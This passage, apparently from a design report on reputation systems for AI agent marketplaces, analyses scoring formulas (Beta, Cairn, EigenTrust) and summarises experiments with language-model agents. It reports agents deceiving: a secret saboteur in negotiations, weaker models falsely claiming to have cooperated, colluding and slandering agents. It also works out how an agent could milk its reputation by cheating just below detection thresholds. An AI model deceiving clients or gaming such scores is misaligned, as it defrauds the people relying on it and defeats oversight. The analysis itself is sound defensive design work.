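Shrinkage protects newcomers well from false complaints. One false complaint from a competitor lowers a new agent's Beta score by 0.167 but its Cairn score by only 0.042. Shrinkage also makes false praise less useful, since one perfect rating raises a new agent's Cairn score only to 0.542.

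Cairn shows the confidence next to the score, because the score alone can mislead. An agent with ten perfect ratings and ten of the worst possible ratings scores 0.5, the same as an agent that nobody has rated. Its confidence is 0.87, while the unrated agent's is 0. When a client asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out agents with a confidence below 0.3. Two ratings from direct use are enough to put an agent above that limit.

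### Room for reputation milking

Cairn's formula simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n(r-s)}{2(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

A newcomer's score is 0.5, and an agent's score is above that whenever its good ratings outweigh its bad ones. If an agent with 20 perfect ratings then cheats 20 clients in a row and all of them complain, its score falls back to 0.5, and it drops below 0.5 only with the 21st complaint.

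Stricter hiring standards give clients only limited protection. If clients hire any agent with a score of at least 0.8, an agent with 20 perfect ratings can cheat three times and still qualify, and one with 100 can cheat 23 times. In the running example, where an honest job earns 3 and a dishonest one earns 5, those 23 jobs earn the agent 46 more than honest work would. This practice, called reputation milking, becomes more profitable as an agent's record grows.

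The agent can also cheat without giving up its reputation. Over a long record, the score approaches the share of good ratings, so the agent can cheat on slightly less than one job in five and stay above 0.8 indefinitely. It then earns an average of about 3.4 per job instead of 3. The earlier result, that honesty is more profitable at discount factors of 0.4 and above, assumed that one bad rating ended the agent's career. If clients only check whether a score is above 0.8, no discount factor makes complete honesty the most profitable plan.

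A designer can give bad ratings more weight than good ones, but this also makes false complaints more damaging. Letting old ratings lose weight limits how much credit an agent can save up. Stronger shrinkage does not help, because it pulls every score towards the middle without changing the point at which bad ratings outweigh good ones.

### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

All the formulas so far treat raters alike. EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to the opinions of agents that have a high score. For each other agent it has dealt with, an agent subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that its opinions add up to 1. Because this total is fixed, an agent cannot increase its influence by exaggerating.

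In an example with three agents, A has had three more good dealings than bad with B and two more with C, so it gives B 0.6 of its total rating and C 0.4. B has had four more good dealings than bad with A and one more with C, so it gives A 0.8 and C 0.2. C has had five more good dealings than bad with A, but more bad dealings than good with B, so it gives its whole rating to A and nothing to B.

| | Praise for A | Praise for B | Praise for C |
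|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| From B | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| From C | 1.0 | 0 | – |

If all three opinions counted equally, B and C would tie, since each collects 0.6 in total. EigenTrust instead looks for scores at which every agent's score equals the praise it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

$$t_A = 0.8\,t_B + t_C, \qquad t_B = 0.6\,t_A, \qquad t_C = 0.4\,t_A + 0.2\,t_B.$$

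With the scores adding up to 1, the solution is 0.47 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. B scores higher than C because all of B's praise comes from A, the agent with the highest score, while some of C's comes from B. In practice, the mechanism starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

Partners that praise only each other could keep their scores high under this rule. EigenTrust therefore reserves part of every agent's praise for a few agents that the designer trusts from the start. Suppose A is such an agent, the reserved part is 20 per cent, and B and C give all their remaining praise to each other. If A has had only bad dealings with both, their scores shrink by a fifth in every round and approach zero. Without the reserve, they would keep the two thirds of the total score they started with. But if A has had a single good dealing with B, all of A's unreserved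 praise goes to B, and B and C end up with 80 per cent of the total. In a larger market, A would spread its praise more widely and they would gain less, but a dishonest pair could still benefit from doing a few honest jobs for a trusted agent.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network of 63 good peers and a varying number of malicious ones, which acted separately and always sent fake files. When malicious peers made up as much as 70 per cent of the network, only about 10 per cent of downloads were fake, and good peers had sent most of those by mistake. The test assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. In the distributed version, peers calculate one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, and a cooperating group that made up more than 40 per cent of the network could corrupt the calculation. A registry that computes all scores itself does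 not have this weakness.

EigenTrust's scores are also only relative, so two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. A zero in the table can mean either that two agents had bad dealings or that they never met.

For AI agents, a bigger concern is the assumption behind EigenTrust's weighting, that agents that do good work also give honest ratings. An agent can exploit this by doing good work and selling favorable ratings. The weighting can also go wrong without any dishonesty. An agent that is bad at repairing programs may still be able to report correctly that someone else's repair failed, but EigenTrust would give its report little weight. Keeping a separate record of how accurate each rater's past ratings were would avoid this, but someone would have to check some of those ratings.

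*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system for choosing among language-model agents, uses a milder version in which each rating counts in proportion to $e^{R}$, where R is the rater's reputation between 0 and 1. Three raters with reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get 47, 32 and 21 per cent of the weight. If half of all raters have a reputation of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the low-reputation half still has 31 per cent of the weight. This limits the harm if the reputations are wrong, but it cannot remove the influence of a large group of bad raters.

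In the experiments by Lou and colleagues, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and were told to act as if their ability were low, medium or high. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, DRF solved 92.9 per cent with 18 agents to choose from, against 88.3 per cent for the best competing system. No test switched off the rater weighting alone, so the gain may come entirely from other parts of the system. Two design details are also questionable. Agents with a reputation above 0.9 are exempt from further reputation checks, which encourages milking. The penalty for bad work, as printed, is the agent's task score multiplied by its reputation and a constant, so worse work earns a smaller penalty, contrary to the paper's description.

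Jøsang and Ismail handle a doubtful rater more carefully by dividing a report into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Seven good ratings and one bad one become 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A client that has a belief of 0.8 in the rater multiplies the first two numbers by 0.8 and adds the remainder to uncertainty, which gives 0.56, 0.08 and 0.36. The score is belief plus half the uncertainty, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.74. If the client has no belief in the rater, the score is 0.5, the same as with no report. A slanderer's complaint therefore doesn't count as praise, which is sensible because even slanderers sometimes rate bad agents.

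### Weighting ratings by the value of the job

Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, some from each other and some from earlier honest sales. The sale fell through when the buyer became suspicious. If every rating counts the same, a seller can easily build a good record through small honest sales, so Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of valuable transactions.

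Suppose an agent does 20 honest jobs worth $5 each and then cheats on a job worth $500. With equal weights, its Beta score falls from 0.955 to 0.913. If a $5 job has a weight of 1 and a $500 job a weight of 100, the score falls to 21/122, or 0.17. The weighted score punishes cheating much better, but too late for the client who lost $500, because the score was still 0.955 when that client hired the agent.

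The score therefore depends on the unit of weight. If a $500 job has a weight of 1, the 20 small jobs together have a weight of 0.2, and the agent's score before the fraud is 1.2/2.2 = 0.545. A client with a $500 job would correctly see that the record provides little evidence about jobs of this size. The mechanism could recalculate the score for each client, using the value of the client's own job as the unit.

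Weighting ratings by transaction value creates a new opportunity for fraud. Two partners can sell each other imaginary services at high prices, and if the money just goes back and forth between them, they pay only the fees. Charging a percentage of each payment makes this more expensive. Value weighting also makes a single false complaint about a large job far more damaging, so ratings of large jobs deserve closer checking.

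### First-hand and reported experience

A client that has hired an agent before has evidence about it that dishonest raters could not have faked. Kamvar and colleagues suggest combining each client's own experience with the general score, so that a client can avoid an agent that has served it badly even if the agent serves everyone else well.

RAPS, the system in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, goes further in separating first-hand evidence from other agents' reports. Each agent keeps its own scores, and a language model checks every answer the agent receives from another. These checks count in full. Reports from other agents count at a discount, and only if the agent already trusts the reporting agent or the report is reasonably close to the agent's own current view. RAPS keeps an agent's reliability as a reporter separate from the quality of its work,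 which avoids the main weakness of EigenTrust's weighting.

The experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. With five honest agents, RAPS answered 88.2 per cent correctly, and 86.9 per cent without the reputation layer. When three of the five gave deliberately misleading arguments, it scored 83.0 per cent with the layer and 33.3 per cent without it. The same model working alone scored 81.7 per cent, so the reputation layer seems mainly to have let the honest agents ignore the others. A dishonest majority would distort pooled ratings, but here each agent could judge the answers itself. That protection is unavailable to a client that cannot judge the work it receives, such as a security audit.

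The consistency test can also penalize a witness for accurately reporting a change in an agent's behavior. Suppose a client has seen 20 good jobs from an agent, and a witness reports three failures and nothing else. The two estimates differ by about 4.5 combined standard deviations, so a strict test would reject the report and count it against the witness, even if the agent has just begun to cheat. Fixed payments for agreement have the same drawback.

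### Scores computed in code or by a language model

An agent's trust score can come from a formula, or a language model can read about the agent's past behaviour and state how far it trusts the agent. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Five language-model agents negotiated over a project with five open issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and each condition had ten such series.

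After every game, the agents scored one another by one of three methods. In the Beta method, the model counted positive and negative events, such as a kept promise or an unexplained reversal, and code turned the counts into a score. In the rubric method, the model worked out five measures of obstruction and updated the score itself. In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria and again updated the score itself.

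An agent counted as having identified the saboteur if it scored the saboteur lower than every honest agent. In the main setting, agents using free-form scoring did this in about 98 per cent of assessments with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in only 75 to 89 per cent with Grok 4.1 Fast. The rubric method showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 95.5 to 97.4 per cent for Grok and 74.0 to 76.9 per cent for Gemini. The Beta method came second with both models, at 89.5 to 95.4 per cent, so it looks like the safest choice when a market's designer does not know which models the agents use.

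The methods also differed in the evidence they used and how they updated old scores, so the study does not isolate the effect of using code instead of model arithmetic. It does not cover the pooling of ratings either, because each agent kept private scores based on its own reading of the negotiations. Code still has the advantage that anyone with the ratings can check the result, which is not guaranteed when a model updates its own scores. Chard and colleagues, for example, can replay Cairn's log to reproduce every score exactly, and they can try a new formula on old ratings.

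One weakness of the Beta method is that a fixed pass mark of 0.5 might let the saboteur through. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the models reported few negative events about it. Honest agents ended with scores of 0.75 to 0.80, so comparing agents with one another would still expose the saboteur.

Good scores did not always lead to good decisions. A second setting had three agreeable agents, one hard bargainer and the saboteur. Without scores, Grok agents in this setting reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of games. The table gives the share when they had scores. The instructions explained what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting.

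| Method | Scores without instructions | The same scores, with instructions added | Scores formed and used with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The agents in the middle column received exactly the scores that other agents had formed without instructions, so their results separate the use of a score from its accuracy. Almost all of the gain came from using the scores better. Sarker and colleagues call the loss from poor use the trust-agreement gap. The instructions did not work by themselves, since agents that received them with random scores did not do significantly better than agents without scores. Gemini agents gained little from the instructions, even though their scores were often more accurate.

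Many failed games came close to a deal, but an honest agent and the saboteur both rejected an acceptable proposal. The honest agent distrusted the saboteur and could have expected it to vote no, yet it noticed that this made its own vote decisive in only 0.8 per cent of these cases. In the terms of indirect reciprocity, the agents had a working assessment rule (how to judge others) but a poor action rule (how to act on those judgements). A registry whose clients are language models should therefore probably publish advice on using its scores and test that advice on each model.

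### What happens when raters lie

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's formula on six kinds of simulated agent, which were simple programs with fixed behaviour, not language models. In each step, an agent chose another agent, gave it a task, saw whether it succeeded, and rated it. The results are averages over 100 runs with different random seeds. The tests used a shrinkage constant of 5, but Cairn uses 3 in practice.

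| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its partners | 1 for partners, 0 for everyone else |
| Camouflage | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

When raters were truthful, the formula gave faulty agents final scores that differed from their real success rates by only 0.017 on average. A client could therefore read a score as an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. EigenTrust's scores cannot be read this way because they are relative.

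Slanderers did almost no harm while they were a clear minority. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the mechanism wrongly flagged more honest agents, eventually nearly 100 per cent of them. Under random assignment, colluders were easy to detect until they became the majority, at which point the detection rate fell sharply.

The abrupt change follows from the formula. If a share q of raters always gives 0 to an honest agent that always succeeds, its score approaches 1 − q, which falls below 0.5 as soon as q exceeds one half. The colluders' own scores approach q, so they rise above 0.5 at the same point. Shrinkage slows the movement towards these values but does not change which side of 0.5 they are on. Copies of one model with a shared blind spot can form such a majority without any plan to deceive.

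Cairn caught 95 per cent of the camouflaged agents before the simulation ended, and the rest in a longer run. But an agent can do much damage before its score falls far enough for Cairn to flag it. A flagged agent got little work, but as its bad ratings aged, its score drifted back towards neutral. Other agents then tried it again, were cheated, and flagged it again.

### How the choice of agents affects the evidence

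The simulation also compared three ways of assigning work. Random assignment ignored scores. Score-weighted assignment made an agent's chance of getting a job proportional to its score. A hard filter sent work only to agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of liars that the mechanism detected with the share of its accusations that were correct, and equals 1 if it makes no mistakes.

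| Way of assigning work | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 |
| In proportion to the score | 0.94 |
| Only above the threshold | 0.07 |

The filter did badly because an agent that gets no work gets no ratings. With a shrinkage constant of 5, a single rating at the bottom of the scale leaves a new agent with a score of 0.472 and a confidence of 0.17. The filter then gives the agent no more work, although the confidence is too low to conclude much about it. Score-weighted assignment still sends the agent a few jobs, and each further failure adds to the evidence against it.

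F1 measures how accurately the mechanism classifies agents, though, not how many clients lose money. A filter that rejects liars after one bad job protects clients from them quite well. It mainly harms good agents that happen to fail early. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a 10 per cent chance of failing its first job, and it then looks like a liar. Nobody would discover the difference until the bad rating had aged. A competitor could also get a good agent rejected with one false complaint. If clients applied the filter literally, they would not hire unrated agents either, because those agents have a confidence of zero.

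Always hiring the agent with the highest score can also concentrate work on one agent. In a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues with 20 good peers, this rule sent more and more downloads to a single peer. A different peer dominated in each run, depending on which had got ahead early. When the chance of selection was proportional to the score, the busiest peer handled 8 per cent of requests, and the network avoided fake files just as well.

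Some work therefore has to go to agents that do not look like the best choice, which computer scientists call exploration. EigenTrust gives peers with a score of zero a 10 per cent chance of being selected. DRF instead adds a bonus to an agent's reputation that is larger for agents with few past jobs:

$$\text{bonus} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where N is the number of jobs that all agents have done and $n_i$ is the number that this agent has done. After 50 jobs in total, the bonus is 0.63 for an agent with 20 jobs and 1.98 for an agent with two. If reputation is the only other factor, an agent with a reputation of 0.2 and two jobs scores 2.18 and beats an agent with a reputation of 0.8 and 20 jobs, which scores 1.43. The bonus shrinks as the newcomer gets more work, so exploration concentrates on agents about which little is known. A fixed 10 per cent is easier to understand but keeps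 testing agents that have already failed many times.

A client that explores by hiring an agent with few ratings risks a bad job, while later clients get most of the benefit of its rating, so few clients will volunteer. The operator can pay for these trial jobs or offer clients a discount on agents with few ratings. It can also limit exploration to small jobs whose results a program can check, though a cautious cheat may behave well on exactly those jobs. Giving jobs to newcomers also gives owners a reason to create many identities, so the operator has to limit how many of these jobs one owner can collect.

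Exploration also weakens deterrence slightly. In the earlier example, one bad rating ends an agent's career. If the agent instead keeps a tenth of its former jobs and cheats on all of them, it earns 0.5 per period where an honest agent earns 3, so it loses 2.5 per period by having cheated. The lowest discount factor at which honesty pays then rises from 0.4 to 2/4.5, or about 0.44. This small increase is worth accepting to be able to correct mistakes.

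## Who sees the record and in how much detail

A score affects behaviour only if somebody sees it. Future clients and trading partners look at the record to decide whom to deal with. The rated agent can use it to work out what it would lose by doing a bad job. Raters may see it just before they file their own rating, which can influence what they write. A designer can give each of these audiences a different view of the record.

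### A badge, a score or a list of jobs

Under Cairn's formula, one bad rating lowers the score of an agent with 20 perfect ratings from 0.895 to 0.861. If the registry shows clients only a badge for scores of at least 0.8, they cannot see the change, and the agent loses no work. If the registry instead publishes the score, and clients' minimum acceptable scores are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, the share of clients willing to hire the agent falls from 98 to 81 per cent.

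In the running example, honest work earns 3 per job and cheating earns 2 extra. Losing 17 per cent of clients for good would cost the agent about 0.5 per period, so honesty would be more profitable at discount factors of about 0.80 or higher. Later good ratings would win some clients back, so the real threshold is higher. Showing only the badge does not deter the first bad job, but it protects honest agents better, because a single false complaint then loses them no clients, compared with 17 per cent when the score is public.

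A list of past jobs gives clients more information than a single score. An agent with 20 good ratings and three bad ones has a score of 0.80 whether the bad ratings came first or last, but a client would worry much more about three recent failures than three early ones. A list can also show that an agent's good ratings all come from debugging when the client needs a security audit. But lists take time to read and may reveal what other clients were working on.

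### When a defection is a punishment

A list of an agent's actions can still mislead if it leaves out whom the agent was dealing with. Suppose agents B and K agree to exchange data, and B sends nothing. This looks like cheating on B's record, but if K cheated its last three partners, B may have been punishing K, which can benefit other agents.

A client would also have to check the records of K's three partners. If all three were cheats themselves, K was punishing them, and B withheld data from an agent that deserved better. Each further step back multiplies the number of jobs to read. If every agent's record covers its last ten jobs, each with a different partner, one step back adds as many as a hundred jobs and two steps back as many as a thousand.

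The difference changes what agents do. Image scoring, the rule that Nowak and Sigmund studied, counts every refusal to help against the agent that refused, so B damages its own reputation by punishing K. A self-interested B would rather deal with K as if nothing had happened, and K could go on cheating.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, looked for rules that avoid this problem. In their model, every agent is in either good or bad standing. An assessment rule has to cover eight cases, since the agent can be good or bad, its partner can be good or bad, and the agent can cooperate or defect. Each case can lead to a good or a bad new standing, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule covers only the four combinations of the two agents' standings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of those. Ohtsuki and Iwasa went through all 4,096 pairs and found eight that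 kept cooperation high and could resist invasion by agents with other action rules. Researchers now call them the leading eight, and they agree on most cases:

| | Partner in good standing | Partner in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | The agent's new standing is good | The eight rules differ |
| Agent defects | The agent's new standing is bad | A good agent stays good; for a bad agent, the rules differ |

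Under all eight rules, B can punish K and keep its good standing, and K can regain good standing by cooperating with a good agent.

A registry that applies such a rule does not have to show clients the whole chain of histories. When B withholds the data, the registry uses K's standing at that moment to update B's. A client then needs to see only B's current standing, or at most a note beside each past action giving the partner's standing at the time.

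This saves a lot of reading, but it makes mistakes more harmful. If a false complaint puts an honest agent in bad standing, others can cheat it without consequences until its standing recovers. Many agent markets can avoid this because an agent that distrusts a client can decline the job. The registry should then not count refusals as failures, and it can still count all cheating against the cheater, whatever the victim's standing.

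### Private opinions drift apart

The leading eight norms work when all agents agree on who is in good standing. A public registry provides that agreement, but agents that keep private records may disagree after a single mistake.

Suppose client 1 missed K's cheating and still thinks well of K. When B withholds its data, client 1 concludes that B has cheated a good agent, while client 2, who knows about K, thinks B did the right thing. Client 1 then refuses to deal with B. Client 2 sees this as a refusal to help a good agent and stops dealing with client 1. The two honest clients are now in conflict because client 1 missed one observation, even though both followed the same rule.

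In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated agents that followed the leading eight rules but formed their own opinions and sometimes misperceived what others did. Most of the eight rules were no longer stable. Even when one did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

This is a good argument for a public record, but when a public record is wrong, every client makes the same mistake at once. An agent may lose all its clients over an unfair public standing, but only one over a single client's unfair private opinion. A public mistake does need correcting only once, however. The operator could also publish the standing and show the evidence only to reviewers, which would protect the clients' business information.

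Private records are less risky when each agent can check the work directly, as in the multiple-choice experiments with RAPS. They do worse when agents have to judge how other agents treat third parties, because those judgements depend on earlier opinions, which may already differ between agents.

### Language models reading histories

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can use such histories. They used five models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made six participants. These included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points in four games where individual interest conflicts with the common good:

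- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that benefits everyone.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

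In the two reputation versions, every model met randomly chosen partners. Models were told that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In the shorter version, a model saw its partner's last three rounds. The longer version added the recent rounds of that partner's former partners, their former partners, and so on. For comparison, other versions let the same players meet repeatedly, or let them sign contracts to pay each other based on their actions.

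The figures below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game figures are rescaled from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Partner's own history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
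| Longer chain of histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Same partners every round | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Reputation helped a good deal in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, a little in the public goods game, and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. It always did worse than repeated play with the same partners.

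In theory, the longer chain should have done better than the shorter history. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the longer chain can support cooperation through threats that agents would want to carry out. Their proof uses a rule called standing, under which an agent goes from good to bad only if it defects when all its partners are good. The rule requires the partners' records and an unlimited history, but the experiment cut histories off after three rounds. With only a partner's own history, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may rely on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

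The longer chain may be less harmful than the averages suggest, because almost two thirds of its disadvantage comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round. The longer chain produced higher payoffs than the shorter history in two of the five settings they tried. The gap between reputation and repeated play is far more consistent.

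When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they were poor at rewarding good behaviour, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Timing may explain part of this, since partners without a history appear only in the first round and cooperation may have declined later. If the pattern is real, though, agents have much less reason to build a good record.

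Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms make it easier than others for an agent to see what they change and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs outright, but a model given a history must infer what it predicts about the partner and then decide how to respond. Extra history can become clutter. The models' written reasoning fits this account. In the reputation games, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions, far more than under the other mechanisms.

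Tewolde and colleagues also caution that their experiment compares particular implementations, so other forms of reputation might do better. The models saw raw histories and had no way to agree on a norm for reading them. A registry that publishes each agent's standing under a stated rule would solve both problems, but they leave explicit norms to future work. There is some reason to think such norms could help, since agents in the negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues used the same scores much better once they had instructions.

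It is unclear how reputation would fare if successful models spread. For the other mechanisms, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The population reached 0.992 with repeated play and 0.999 with contracts, but fell to 0.021 without a mechanism. These simulations need a payoff for each pairing of models, which the reputation games do not have because partners change every round. They write that they "cannot sensibly construct a metagame" for reputation, so their finding that selection strengthens cooperation does not cover it.

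### Gossip as a written judgement

A mechanism can let someone who was there write down what happened and what they thought of it, instead of giving future partners a raw history. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents do this in public messages, which the paper calls gossip.

The main test is a donation game. In each round, one agent can give up an amount c so that another receives a larger amount b. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. If only the two agents involved learn what happened, a self-interested agent should never give, because nobody who could reward it will find out.

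Now suppose that recipients report truthfully and that an agent which refuses to give never receives anything again. Giving costs c now. In return, the agent receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. With a discount factor d, giving pays if

$$c \le \frac{db-d^2c}{1-d^2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

If the gift is worth five times what the giver gives up, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that the threshold is the same whether everybody sees every action or only hears about it from recipients. They also point out that universal defection remains stable, because no agent gains by giving if the others ignore the messages.

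In the experiments, each recipient wrote a message in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. All agents could read these messages before deciding whether to give. The discount factor was 0.99, and the game had no fixed end. The table shows how often agents gave.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
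| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip helped every model, though the three lowest figures are uncertain. They come from five runs each and have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, though some chat models kept giving. Theory predicts refusal because an agent has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, which removes the reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the start. An owner who has already decided to retire an agent is in a similar position.

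The wording of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were told that 1 was positive. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. Readers can learn from a written judgement, but not from a single digit, whether a refusal was justified. That may also be why gossip did so much better than the histories Tewolde and colleagues tested, though the two studies used different games and discount factors, and one mixed models while the other reported each model separately.

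Agents can lie in public messages. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped giving to agents that kept refusing. In another test, agents could also report on their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest, while weaker ones sometimes refused to give and then claimed to have given, which lowered their own earnings in the long run. A registry where identities are easy to create could contain many more than two liars, and a client who has never dealt with an agent has no experience to check the messages against.

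### Gossip with a choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a system that combines private opinions with gossip. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives the partner a score from -1 to 1. It also records how it thinks others see it. If it is particularly satisfied or dissatisfied, it can tell other agents, which then revise their own opinions. Language models make all these updates without a fixed formula.

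Agents can also end a connection with a partner they no longer trust, or form one with an agent that has a good reputation. This means they don't have to punish a cheat by cheating it in return, which removes some of the confusion about who is punishing whom.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in the prisoner's dilemma, in a resource-sharing task based on a field experiment with people, and in an investment game. In all three, cooperation broke down without RepuNet and survived with it. Agents with good reputations formed close, lasting groups and cut off those that exploited others.

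Because RepuNet combines gossip, reputation and partner choice, the main comparison cannot show which matters most. When Ren and colleagues removed the components one at a time, cooperation fell each time and sometimes collapsed, so a registry that copied only the written opinions might not get the same result. Zhu and colleagues argue that the study started with some altruistic agents, which would make cooperation easier to sustain than in a market of purely self-interested ones.

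Ren and colleagues also found that, unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on good news about others. If this holds more widely, a market that relies on voluntary gossip among language models could miss many of the complaints that deter cheating. A designer could require a report after every job, so that agents can't hide a bad experience by staying silent.

### Telling the agent that it has a record

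The rated agent also has to know that a record exists, or it has no reason to behave better for the sake of its reputation. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to this knowledge. They used three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions without a long reasoning step. All five are small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and free to download.

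Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The model saw the stranger's public score, from -5 to 5, and a short list of the stranger's past actions. In half the trials, the model was told that its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, with a point added for cooperating and a point taken away for defecting. In the other half, it was told that its choice was anonymous.

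| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cooperation when the choice was recorded | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Rise in cooperation when the stranger had a high score instead of a low one | 0.532 | 0.372 |

A rise of 0.116 means that the models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often. Both groups responded far more strongly to the stranger's reputation than to the prospect of gaining one themselves. The instruction-tuned models sometimes cooperated less when told that the choice would be recorded.

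The models played only one round and could never benefit from a good score, so the experiment measures their reaction to a statement about the future. An agent that sees its score affect its income might react more strongly. Some of the effect may also come from the wording, because the models read in the statement about recording that cooperation would earn a point. A prompt that mentioned the record but not what would raise the score could separate the effect of the record from the effect of the wording.

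Jung and colleagues also tried a short reminder that the best choice in one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. They gave it to a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in repeated games against generous and exploitative opponents. Qwen cooperated more with the generous opponents than with the exploitative ones, by 53 percentage points without the reminder and 80 with it. Llama hardly changed, and it cooperated slightly more with the exploitative opponents with or without the reminder. In group play, the reminder also made Qwen cooperate more and defect later, but it had much less effect on Llama.

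The paper's conclusion describes this as a reminder about future reputations, but the prompt mentions only payoffs. Jung and colleagues report its effect for repeated and group play, not for the trials with recorded choices, so it is unclear whether the reminder makes a model give more weight to its public record. An operator could easily test this by adding the reminder to half of those trials.

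### Showing the agent how its score works

An agent that knows how its score is computed can respond to it more sensibly. Suppose clients report half of all cheating, which makes honesty the better choice for an agent with a discount factor of at least 0.57. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 should then be honest, but if it believes that clients report only one case in ten, it will put the threshold at 0.87 and cheat. This mistake hurts both the agent and its clients. Publishing the reporting rate would prevent it, though the operator would have to check some jobs itself to estimate the rate. And if the true rate were low, publishing it would encourage cheating.

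Honest agents also need to know why their scores fell. A repair agent whose score drops from 0.895 to 0.861 learns very little from the number. If it can see that a rater objected to a change in the test file, its owner can correct the instructions, replace the model or contest the rating.

A language-model agent can take the formula into account only if the formula is in its training data, its instructions or something it reads during the job, so publishing the formula on a website may not be enough. The agent's owner can use the published formula even if the agent hasn't seen it, for example to decide how much to spend on a better model.

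A dishonest agent that knows the formula and its clients' pass mark can calculate how many bad jobs it can get away with. Keeping the formula secret makes this harder, but probably not for long, because an owner with many agents can try different behaviour on each and watch the scores. Secrecy would also prevent honest agents from finding errors in the calculation.

A better compromise is to publish the rating formula but hide which jobs the operator will inspect and what the tests contain. The agent would know that failing a test lowers its score, and by how much, so it could work out that cheating is risky without learning when it is safe. After a check, the operator can explain the rating to the agent and replace any test the explanation reveals. The operator can decide separately how soon to show the agent a new rating, since seeing it early may give the agent time to retaliate.

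### What raters see before they rate

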